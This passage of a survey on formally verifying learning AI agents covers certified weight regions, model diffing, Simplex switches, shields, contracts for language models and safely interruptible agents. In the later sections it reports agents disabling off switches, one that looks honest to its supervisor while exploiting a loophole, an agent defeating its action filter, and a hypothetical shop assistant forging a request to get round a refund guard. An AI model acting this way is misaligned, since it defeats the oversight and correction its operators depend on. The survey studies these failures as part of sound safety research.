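Any update with $2|\Delta w| + |\Delta b| \le 0.5$ therefore keeps the output within the limit. For example, raising the weight to 2.2 and the bias to 0.55 uses 0.45 of the 0.5 slack, and the new maximum output is 4.95.

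Like Gordon's quick test for response properties, this one can give false alarms. Lowering the weight to 1.5 would fail the test, even though the maximum would drop to 3.5. The test must also measure every change from the verified weights. Three updates that each add 0.1 to the weight would pass one at a time, but together they raise the maximum to 5.1.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for whole networks in which only the last layer's weights change. Roughly, the old case splits still settle the property if the size of the change is at most

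$$\frac{\text{slack in the old proof}}{\text{largest signal reaching the last layer}}.$$

For the single neuron with a fixed bias, this gives $0.5/2 = 0.25$, the same answer as before. They derived no such formula for changes to earlier layers, whose effects pass through every later layer.

### Reusing the old case splits

If an update exceeds the slack, the verifier has to run again, but it can start from the old list of cases. IVAN, a tool built by Ugare and colleagues, computes new bounds for the cases where the old proof ended and splits a case further only if that case no longer passes. It also discards splits that helped little the first time and favours neurons whose splits helped a lot. In a small worked example, a proof from scratch needs nine rounds of bounding. Reusing the old cases cuts this to five, and discarding a useless split cuts it to three.

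A bad choice of cases can waste time, but it can't make IVAN accept a false property, because IVAN checks every case against the new weights.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after rounding their weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, which people do to make networks run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as proving from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. In the best case, it took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Properties that were already easy to prove sometimes took slightly longer.

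They also randomly changed every weight by up to a set percentage. The table shows IVAN's speed relative to a fresh proof, so a number below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small photographs, standard | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
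| Small photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With larger changes, the cases that suited the old network no longer suit the new one. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning does. But they didn't time IVAN on networks that had learned something new, so it is unclear how much time it would save for a learning agent.

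IVAN carries over only a guess about which cases to try. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to also carry over conclusions, by recording combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. However, this method applies when the network stays the same and the property or input region changes, while a learning agent needs to recheck the same property and input region after its network changes.

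### Training that tries to keep the proof

Another approach is to train the network so that the proof stays valid. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to each verified property. Each certificate lists a range for every neuron, chosen so that the ranges in one layer guarantee the ranges in the next, and the last layer's ranges guarantee the property. A checker can then check the layers one at a time.

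The method first adds a few artificial examples from the region that the certificate covers, labelled by the old network. During training, it penalises neurons for leaving their ranges. If the certificate still breaks, the method tries to verify the property from scratch. If that also fails, it adjusts biases to push the neurons back into range and widens the ranges where the property allows.

Pham and Sun tested this on networks with 139 to 4,582 neurons. Ordinary retraining broke the property in 5 of 42 ACAS Xu networks and all 50 properties of two image classifiers, but preserved all ten fairness properties of a network trained on census data. Their method preserved all 102 properties. The artificial examples were mostly responsible, since they preserved all but one property without any of the other steps.

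The certificates can remain valid even when the network loses other abilities. In a longer experiment, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. All 25 certificates, which concerned pictures of 0s and 1s, still held after four rounds of retraining, but accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 fell to zero. Including a fifth of the old data in the retraining raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

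Certificates can also make learning harder. In the same kind of experiment with small photographs, again with a fifth of the old data, the certified network finished with 33.8% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 45.8% but lost 17 of the 25 certificates.

For a small controller, the designer may be able to check the network after every round of training and train it further if it fails. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which the network passes only if there is a proof of its stability or performance. The proof depends only on the final weights, not on how training found them.

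### Certified regions of weights

These methods can check whether a proof still holds only after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead computes, before training, a region of weights in which every network meets the requirement. It again uses interval bounds, but gives a range to each weight as well as to each neuron.

For the single neuron, one such region allows weights from 1.9 to 2.1 and biases from 0.2 to 0.8. The worst combination gives $2.1 \times 2 + 0.8 = 5$, which is exactly the limit. Training can use any method and any data, because after each step the software moves any weight or bias that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

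Another valid region fixes the bias at 0.5 and allows weights from 1.75 to 2.25. Which region is better depends on what the network needs to learn next. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a region computed without regard to the next task left the network with only 20% accuracy on that task. Accuracy rose to about 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used sample data from the next task to decide which weights needed room to change, but an agent's designer will often have no such data.

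The guarantee is also weaker than the ones for ACAS Xu. It sets a minimum for average accuracy on a sample of data from the old task, with a statistical margin for other data from the same source. It doesn't protect the answer to any particular input, so a network that must stay 90% accurate could still learn to get the most dangerous tenth of cases wrong.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, applied certified regions to agents and obtained a guarantee for every dangerous situation on a list. The designer first lists every state in which some action could lead straight to harm, and marks the safe actions there. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent always takes the most probable one. If a state has $m$ safe actions, the method requires

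$$\text{total probability of the safe actions} > \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(m+1)$, while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. The method searches for a large region of weights in which this holds in every listed state, and restricts training to that region.

In one test, Anisimov and colleagues trained ten agents by each method to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained them on a second map with the holes in different places. They tested the agents on both maps.

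| Training on the second map | No fall on the first map | Reached the goal on the first map | Reached the goal on the second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified region | 100% | 90% | 100% |

An agent that never falls in counts as safe even if it never reaches the goal, which is why the first two columns differ.

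The proof covers only the holes on the first map. It also requires a finite list of dangerous states, and would fail if the agent sometimes chose actions at random. It does not guarantee that the region contains a network that can do the new job, although in this case the region did contain one. On larger maps, up to eight by eight squares, performance on the second map dropped modestly.

### Designing a network for rechecking

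All these methods work best on small networks with few inputs. A verifier can split the input ranges into smaller pieces when there are five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but it can't do this efficiently with thousands of pixels and must split on neurons instead. Extra layers also make verification harder because the bounds widen at each one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network the certified ranges for the early layers may become so narrow that those layers can barely change.

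Building the agent from separate modules, with stated limits on what passes between them, also helps. Suppose one module sets a robot's speed and a second applies the brakes. If a proof covers the brake module for every speed up to 5, the designer can retrain the speed module and recheck only that its output never exceeds 5. If the speed module learns to output 5.2, the proof no longer covers the robot, even though the brake module hasn't changed.

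*Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) describes a certificate that stops being useful when the features it relies on change. The certificate uses a classifier's internal features to determine whether to accept an update to the classifier, and it was designed for an update method that does not change those features. The paper also tests the certificate on Tent, a method that does change them. The certificate accepted only 4.3% of Tent's updates and preserved 0.6% of the available improvement.

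Designers should also leave a margin for rounding errors, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the contest's earlier rules allowed a small numerical tolerance, so in principle one tool could have proved a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance for inputs and stopped borderline counterexamples from overruling a proof.

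### Why large language models are out of reach

Ladner and colleagues still describe verifying neural networks as an open problem. Large language models have billions of parameters, but according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), verifiers run out of time or give bounds too wide to be useful beyond roughly ten million.

Even a much faster verifier could not check every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try every one in the worst case. A proof therefore needs a set of prompts with some structure to exploit, such as all those that fit a template. The paper also considers training a model so that small input changes can have only small effects, but finds that this reduces accuracy and gives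 certificates too weak to justify the loss.

A language model also samples its words at random, one after another, whereas the usual verifiers assume a fixed output for each input. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this randomness, one prompt at a time. Its verifier builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and runs a fixed check on each finished response. If responses with a total probability of 90% have passed, 4% have failed and 6% remain unexplored, the true chance of passing must be between 90% and 96%.

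In tests on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, this method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. But the result is only as reliable as the check, and it provides no certainty about other prompts. For a learning agent, the calculation would have to start again after every update, because new weights change the probabilities and a new memory note changes the prompt.

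Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied certified regions to language models, but only to one small layer that classified text, for example as hateful or not. The language model underneath stayed frozen. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The proof covered a circuit the researchers had built, not the model's original mechanism.

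### Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Nobody can prove that a retrained language model is still safe, so researchers look for what has changed inside it, which is called model diffing. They usually compare features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with something recognisable, such as flattery or computer code. A small extra network called a sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary of features by reconstructing the model's activity from a few of them at a time. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, so a feature that is strong in one model and weak in the other points to a change.

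A new feature doesn't always come from the training. It may appear only because the researchers ran the model on new kinds of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes a way to separate these causes. The review starts with a dictionary learned from the original model, then adapts it in three stages:

1. to the original model reading the new training data;
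2. to the retrained model reading the old data;
3. to the retrained model reading the new data.

Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the training.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that such comparisons, known as model diffing, have helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They have also helped with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they meet a hidden trigger. The paper suggests, without testing it, that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release.

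Small changes are harder to find. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the few features that matter after narrow fine-tuning. The paper proposes a method for these cases. The gap is serious for learning agents because many of their updates are narrow. If an AI shop assistant learned to give refunds whenever a customer mentioned a bad rating, its network might change very little. Researchers might also miss the change entirely if their texts contained no such customers.

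Researchers can compare the model before and after training with less work by tracking one trait chosen in advance. They find the direction in the model's activity that separates, for example, refusals from other responses, then measure whether training has moved the model along it. This can miss any trait that nobody thought to measure, and the result can also depend on where in the text researchers measure. Cao and colleagues' probe, a similar method, showed the damage just before the answer began but not at the last word of the request.

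Comparing weights or features can't replace checking the whole agent. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent fell by nearly half because its memory and prompt changed, while its language model stayed the same. Comparing the model before and after, without the new memory and prompt, would have found no difference.

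## A fixed guard around a learning component

Nobody can yet prove that a large network is still safe after retraining, but a designer can put a fixed guard between the network and the world. The guard checks each action the network proposes and replaces it if necessary, so the designer only needs a proof for the guard.

The shop's refund tool is a simple guard. If it refuses a payment, nobody is worse off. A moving machine such as a car needs more than a refusal, because it keeps moving after the guard rejects its next command. Gordon had objected that blocking an action gives no assurance about what follows. The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues introduced for control systems, addresses this objection by keeping a second controller ready to take over.

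### How Simplex works

As Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe it, a Simplex system has three parts:

- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, such as a neural network that keeps learning;
- a baseline controller, which may perform poorly but is simple enough to verify;
- a switch that decides which of them controls the machine.

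The baseline controller can't rescue the machine from every situation, so the switch has to hand over early enough. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\beta(s)$ be the baseline controller's action in state $s$, and $U$ the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states with

$$R \cap U = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad f(s,\beta(s)) \in R \ \text{ for every } s \in R.$$

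In words, no state in $R$ is unsafe, and the baseline controller keeps the machine in $R$ once it is there. At each time step, the learner proposes an action $a$ and the switch checks whether $f(s,a)$ is in $R$. If it is, the machine carries out $a$. Otherwise, it carries out $\beta(s)$.

The safety proof is a short induction.

1. The machine starts in a state in $R$.
2. Suppose it is in $R$ at time $t$. If the switch accepts the learner's action, the next state is in $R$, because that is what the switch checked. If the switch rejects it, the next state is in $R$ by the definition of $R$.
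3. So the machine is in $R$ at every time step, and no state in $R$ is unsafe.

The proof does not depend on how the learner chose $a$. The learner could be a well-trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator, and its weights could change between any two steps. Learning therefore requires no new proof, even though Simplex puts no limits on what the learner may learn.

### A car approaching an obstacle

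Suppose a learning controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The baseline controller simply brakes at 5 m/s², which stops a car moving at $v$ m/s in $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres, or 40 m at 20 m/s.

The switch can't wait until the gap is 40 m, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds and the learner might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. In the worst case,

$$\begin{aligned}
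\text{distance before the next check} &= 20(0.1) + \tfrac12(2)(0.1)^2 = 2.01 \text{ m},\\
\text{speed at the next check} &= 20 + 2(0.1) = 20.2 \text{ m/s},\\
\text{stopping distance from there} &= 20.2^2/10 \approx 40.80 \text{ m}.
\end{aligned}$$

The total is about 42.8 m. With a larger gap, the car can still stop in time whatever the learner does before the next check. When the gap falls below 42.8 m, the switch must act, since the next check could come too late. If the switch checked only once a second, the required gap would be 69.4 m.

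A switch that checks the proposed action can often leave the learner in control for longer. At a gap of 42.5 m, it must block full acceleration but can let the learner hold its speed. Holding speed uses 2 m of the gap and leaves 40.5 m, half a metre more than the car needs. Phan and colleagues describe both kinds of switch, and a third for actions whose results are uncertain, which computes every state the machine could reach within one time step.

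### Retraining the learner after a handover

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge after a handover until a person re-enables the learner. Nothing corrects the learner either, so it may soon repeat the mistake. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture addresses both problems. While the baseline controller drives, the learner, a neural network, keeps proposing actions that the machine doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts where each action would have led, and training penalises any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The switch returns control to the learner when the machine is well clear of danger.

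Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover hands over control if its next step would bring an obstacle within about 0.41 m. It returns control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching. The rule for returning control can't make the rover unsafe, because the switch still checks every action afterwards.

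Of the rover's 10,000 runs from random starting points, 456 included a handover. The baseline controller controlled the rover for about 71,000 time steps, each of which gave one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its guard from 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
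| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million more samples of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues think retraining in use worked better because it focuses on situations the machine gets into. The retrained rover failed in 8 runs, so it still needs its guard.

In another simulation, a network controlled a diabetic patient's insulin pump, and the baseline controller switched the pump off. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none after 61 updates. The researchers had deliberately undertrained this network, so it was easy to improve.

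The actions a learner is trained on strongly affect how safe it would be without its guard. Phan and colleagues trained some networks to balance a pendulum using the safe actions that the guard had substituted, and others using the networks' own actions with a penalty. After a million training steps, the first group proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the second group never did. Both groups would have been safe behind the guard, so an agent's clean record behind a guard is no evidence that it would be safe without one.

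Later designs relax other parts of Simplex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces the advance proof that the baseline controller is safe with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. Because the method doesn't depend on how either controller works internally, the baseline controller could in principle keep learning too.

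### Shields computed from a rule

In Simplex, an engineer has to supply the baseline controller. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues instead compute the guard, which they call a shield, from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the world (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017).

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The learner opens and closes the valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry:

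$$\Box(0 < \text{level} < 100).$$

To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield has to plan ahead, because an overflow can become unavoidable before it happens. If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres, it can't close it again for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres can flow in with none flowing out, bringing the tank to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

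The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the world. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the world could force the agent into a marked one, whatever the agent did, and repeats this step until it finds no more. From each remaining state, at least one action keeps the agent among the remaining states. The shield allows all such actions and no others. The game for the water tank has 602 states.

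The correctness proof is the same induction as for Simplex, with the unmarked states in place of $R$, and it again assumes nothing about the learner. $R$ contains only the states from which one particular controller can recover, whereas the unmarked states include every state from which some strategy could succeed. A shield therefore interferes as little as its model allows. However, the designer has to describe the relevant part of the world with a finite number of states.

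A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by checking the choice and correcting it if necessary. The second method works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulated worlds. Without a shield, a car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent followed both rules and scored about the same as it did without the shield.

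The shield has to stay on after training. If the learner is penalized for each blocked action, it may still not learn to avoid them all. If it instead receives the reward that the substituted action earned, it may learn to prefer a blocked action, because choosing it always led to a good outcome.

Shields have developed further in theory than in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they have had few applications in reinforcement-learning research, partly because building a suitable model takes considerable expertise, and offers software to make this easier. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) presents a method that both prevents harm and makes a simulated robot meet deadlines while it learns, such as visiting a moving target within a set time.

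### Contracts for language models

A program can check a language model's output before using it, even though nobody has a function $f$ that predicts how a conversation will continue. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts every call to a model inside a wrapper with a contract, which requires the output to satisfy a condition $\Psi$ whenever the input satisfies a condition $\Phi$.

1. It asks the model for an answer and checks whether the answer satisfies $\Psi$.
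2. If the answer fails, the wrapper gives the model a list of the conditions it broke and asks again, up to a limit of five attempts in the experiments.
3. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback, a short ordinary program that a verifier has already proved to satisfy $\Psi$.

Every output has either passed the check or come from the fallback. If $G_\theta$ is the wrapped model with weights $\theta$, then

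$$\text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x, \quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, G_\theta(x)).$$

The same verifier then proves that the whole agent meets its specification, using only the contracts of the wrapped calls. Training can therefore change the weights in any way without affecting the proof.

In a small example that used neural networks instead of a language model, an agent had to fit a curve $y = ax^d$ to noisy data, under the condition that $y \ge \sqrt{x}$ when $x \ge 1$, with a similar condition for smaller $x$. The wrappers kept $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8, and the verifier proved that every curve with $a$ and $d$ in these ranges meets the conditions. Training then gave $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which is very close to the true curve, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

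The contracts hold whatever the weights are, but only if some assumptions that the system doesn't prove are true. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the user's axioms are true, that the library functions, including those used in the checks, do what their descriptions say, and that the software that translates the verified program into Python makes no errors. If a shop's refund checker misread dates, for example, the proof would still succeed and the agent would pay out on expired claims.

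The theorem covers changes to weights but not to the agent's program. SEVerA has a language model write and revise that program, so each new version needs its own proof before the system accepts it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the contracts on four kinds of task but tuned weights on only two of them, maths problems and curve fitting. Tuning was too expensive for customer service, and for program verification they used a commercial model whose weights they could not change. The zero violations in customer service are evidence that the wrapper works, but they are not new evidence about learned weights.

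| Task | Violations, model alone | Violations with contracts | Success, model alone | Success with contracts | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 76.3% | 0% | 11.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 68.4% | 0% | 13.2% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Maths problems | 10.6% | 0% | 38.3% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The search for a better program produced most of the improvement in customer service. Without contracts, it already achieved success rates of 49.4% for retail and 44.7% for airlines, but with violations in 10.3% and 25.5% of cases. Adding contracts removed the violations without reducing success, and they seem to have increased it, though the airline and maths tests each had fewer than 50 cases.

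If a contract enforced the shop's rule against unrequested refunds, its fallback could be to pass the case to the owner. A fallback is usually safe because it does little. In the customer service tests, the fallbacks alone resolved only about 5% of requests. Even the complete agents left nearly half of the requests unresolved, and no contract required them to resolve any.

Other recent designs also put learned agents behind guards. In *GURU* (2026), which manages critical engineering work, a rules engine decides when to replace an agent's proposal with the result of a validated solver. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate between AI agents and the cloud infrastructure they propose to change. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but whether a change is a mistake depends partly on its meaning, so the gate can give only probabilistic assurance that it is not one.

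### How learners respond to a guard

The Simplex proof holds for any learner, but a learner can still respond to its guard in undesirable ways. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied the case where the guard is a person with a stop button.

In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors even though the owner wants boxes carried in.

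Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, they move the old entry towards

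$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:}\quad & r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),\\
\text{Sarsa:}\quad & r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{actual}}),
\end{aligned}$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, even if somebody prevents the robot from taking it. Leaving the discount aside, it values being outside at 1, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, interruptions included. It values being outside at 0.5, so the robot stays in.

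Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also gave a simple fix, Safe Sarsa, which replaces the actual next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy. In response to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, they proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment.

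*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including a switch or a shield. It compares four algorithms, including Virtual Sarsa, which uses the same correction as Safe Sarsa; Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the actions that actually happen; and evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward.

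In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions would then be random. In the third, the agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and both versions had a loophole that gave extra reward. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the policy used the loophole there.

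| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, uses the loophole and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, uses the loophole and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, where nobody stops it |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in the simulation and uses the loophole in reality |

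Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the override. Empirical Sarsa steers away from states where future overrides happen, but ignores how an override affects its current action. Evolution strategies also adapt the policy itself, so the agent they trained learned to look honest to its supervisor. It received the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that get caught are preferable because they reveal the flaw in the reward.

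The whisky test shows a drawback of ignoring overrides, since an agent that ignores them also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes handle both overrides and self-damage correctly by choosing how to record each kind of interference. If the training records list the action the agent intended and treat the drunken stumble as an effect of the environment, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky.

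These results don't carry over directly to a strict guard. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail and make the failures rarer over time. A Simplex switch can't allow such failures, because it has to take over every time the car gets too close. Q-learning behind such a switch gets no data on what a blocked action would have done, so its estimate for that action never improves on the initial guess. This may partly explain why Phan and colleagues' pendulum networks performed so badly without their guard.

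Neural Simplex deliberately teaches the learner about the guard by penalising actions that trigger it. That makes sense for a rover, where the guard acts because an obstacle is close. It is riskier if the learner can influence what the guard measures, since it could also avoid the penalty by distorting those measurements. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated its action filter, itself a learned model.

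How far any of this applies to language-model agents is an open question. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include the usual reinforcement learning for language models, can easily be made safely interruptible. Language-model agents can also adapt without changes to their weights. For example, if the refund tool keeps rejecting payments, the shop's assistant might note that the tool requires a request in the mailbox, and then use its own email tool to put one there.

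### What a guard cannot guarantee

A guard covers only properties that its designers can specify and its sensors can detect. The submarine's shield controls when the submarine surfaces but does nothing about enemy fire. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and its safety proof assumes that no obstacle sticks out more than a centimetre into the blind spot between two of them. A thin pole could violate this assumption. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves the cooperation between learned and safety components to perception, the stage where a machine detects what is around it.

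A guard may also be overcautious. The car's switch brakes at 42.8 m even if the next lane is empty, because its baseline controller can't steer. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) trace this problem to a certified region that is smaller than the true one, which makes the switch take over too early. Their system has several verified controllers, computes a safe region for the current circumstances, and switches between the controllers during a recovery. In their tests, it kept a vehicle with a learned controller safe despite injected faults.

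Some tasks have no good fallback. Switching off an insulin pump can't undo an excessive dose, so the guard has to act before the dose. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Passing a case to the shop's owner is safe for refunds, but it may not help a customer whose parcel is about to leave for the wrong address.

Finally, the proof assumes a correct model of the world. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a handover at 42.8 m comes too late. In the worst case considered above, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the proof is valid for a dry road. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding, and their guarantee no longer holds once something happens that the model rules out. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers seldom know the relevant dynamics in advance. Its method estimates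 them from samples and builds a shield for the worst case consistent with the data, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

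## When the guard's model of the world is wrong

The proof for the car's switch assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², so it doesn't cover wet roads. The designer could cover them by assuming 3 m/s² from the start, but the guard would then have to allow 67 m instead of 40 m for stopping from 20 m/s, and it would take over too early on dry roads.

A guard can do better if it starts out cautious and learns how good the brakes are. The guard itself then changes as it learns, whereas Simplex and ordinary shields keep the guard fixed.

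### Keeping several models at once

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, describe a machine and its surroundings with a single logical formula:

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [\{\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant}\}^*]\ \text{safe}.$$

Here ctrl is the control program, which determines the actions the machine may take in each state, and plant is a set of differential equations for how the world then changes. The star means that the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "in every state this can lead to". The formula therefore means that if the machine starts in a state that satisfies init, the property safe always holds. Its proof is a script that a theorem prover can run.

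Suppose the designer changes the braking rate in the equations from 5 to 4. The formula may now be false, because the control program still leaves only enough room to stop on a dry road. She has to change the control program too, and the old proof script may no longer work. A verification-preserving model update makes these changes together: it takes a formula with its proof and returns a new formula with a new proof, for the same safety property.

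Fulton and Platzer built a small library of such updates. One replaces an unknown constant with a measured value. Another adds an error term to the equations, for imperfect sensors or motors, and adjusts the control program to allow for it. A third lets an obstacle that was assumed to be stationary move in a circle, and makes the machine keep clear of the whole circle. The most ambitious needs no starting model. It searches for linear equations that fit recorded data, then derives a control program and a proof.

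Fulton and Platzer note that updates are possible while the machine runs but easiest beforehand, because they take a lot of computation. The designer therefore uses them to prepare a list of candidate models, each with its own proof. At every step, the agent then does the following:

1. It compares what has just happened with each candidate's equations, and discards any candidate that rules it out.
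2. It works out which actions are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. Its learner chooses one of these actions by any method.

Suppose the car's candidates have braking rates of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At first the car must allow 67 m for stopping. Braking is safe under all three candidates, and one measurement of how fast the car slows can rule out two of them. If the road is dry, the car can then allow only 40 m. One version of the algorithm favours such informative actions.

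The theorem guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the original candidates is accurate and the remaining candidates always have at least one safe action in common. Observations never contradict the accurate candidate, so the agent never discards it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that candidate, and the proof for that candidate covers the result. The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is accurate.

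If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², none of the three candidates is accurate. The car may first brake too late, and the result of that braking rules out all three candidates. The published algorithm allows an action if every remaining candidate permits it, so it allows every action once none remain. A designer would need to add an emergency response for when this happens.

Changing conditions cause a similar problem. A car that discards the wet-road candidate on a dry stretch doesn't get it back when the rain starts.

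In one simulation, a car followed another while an unknown factor multiplied its acceleration. The factor stayed constant within each of 1,000 training episodes but could differ between them. The new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for an earlier method built around one model, and it earned more reward. In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The new method restored the full list of candidates between the two tasks, a good remedy when the designer knows where conditions may change.

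The list of models in these experiments included the accurate one, so the experiments don't show how often a designer would think of it. Fulton and Platzer also translated the safety checks into Python by hand, a step the proofs don't cover.

### One proof for every value of an unknown

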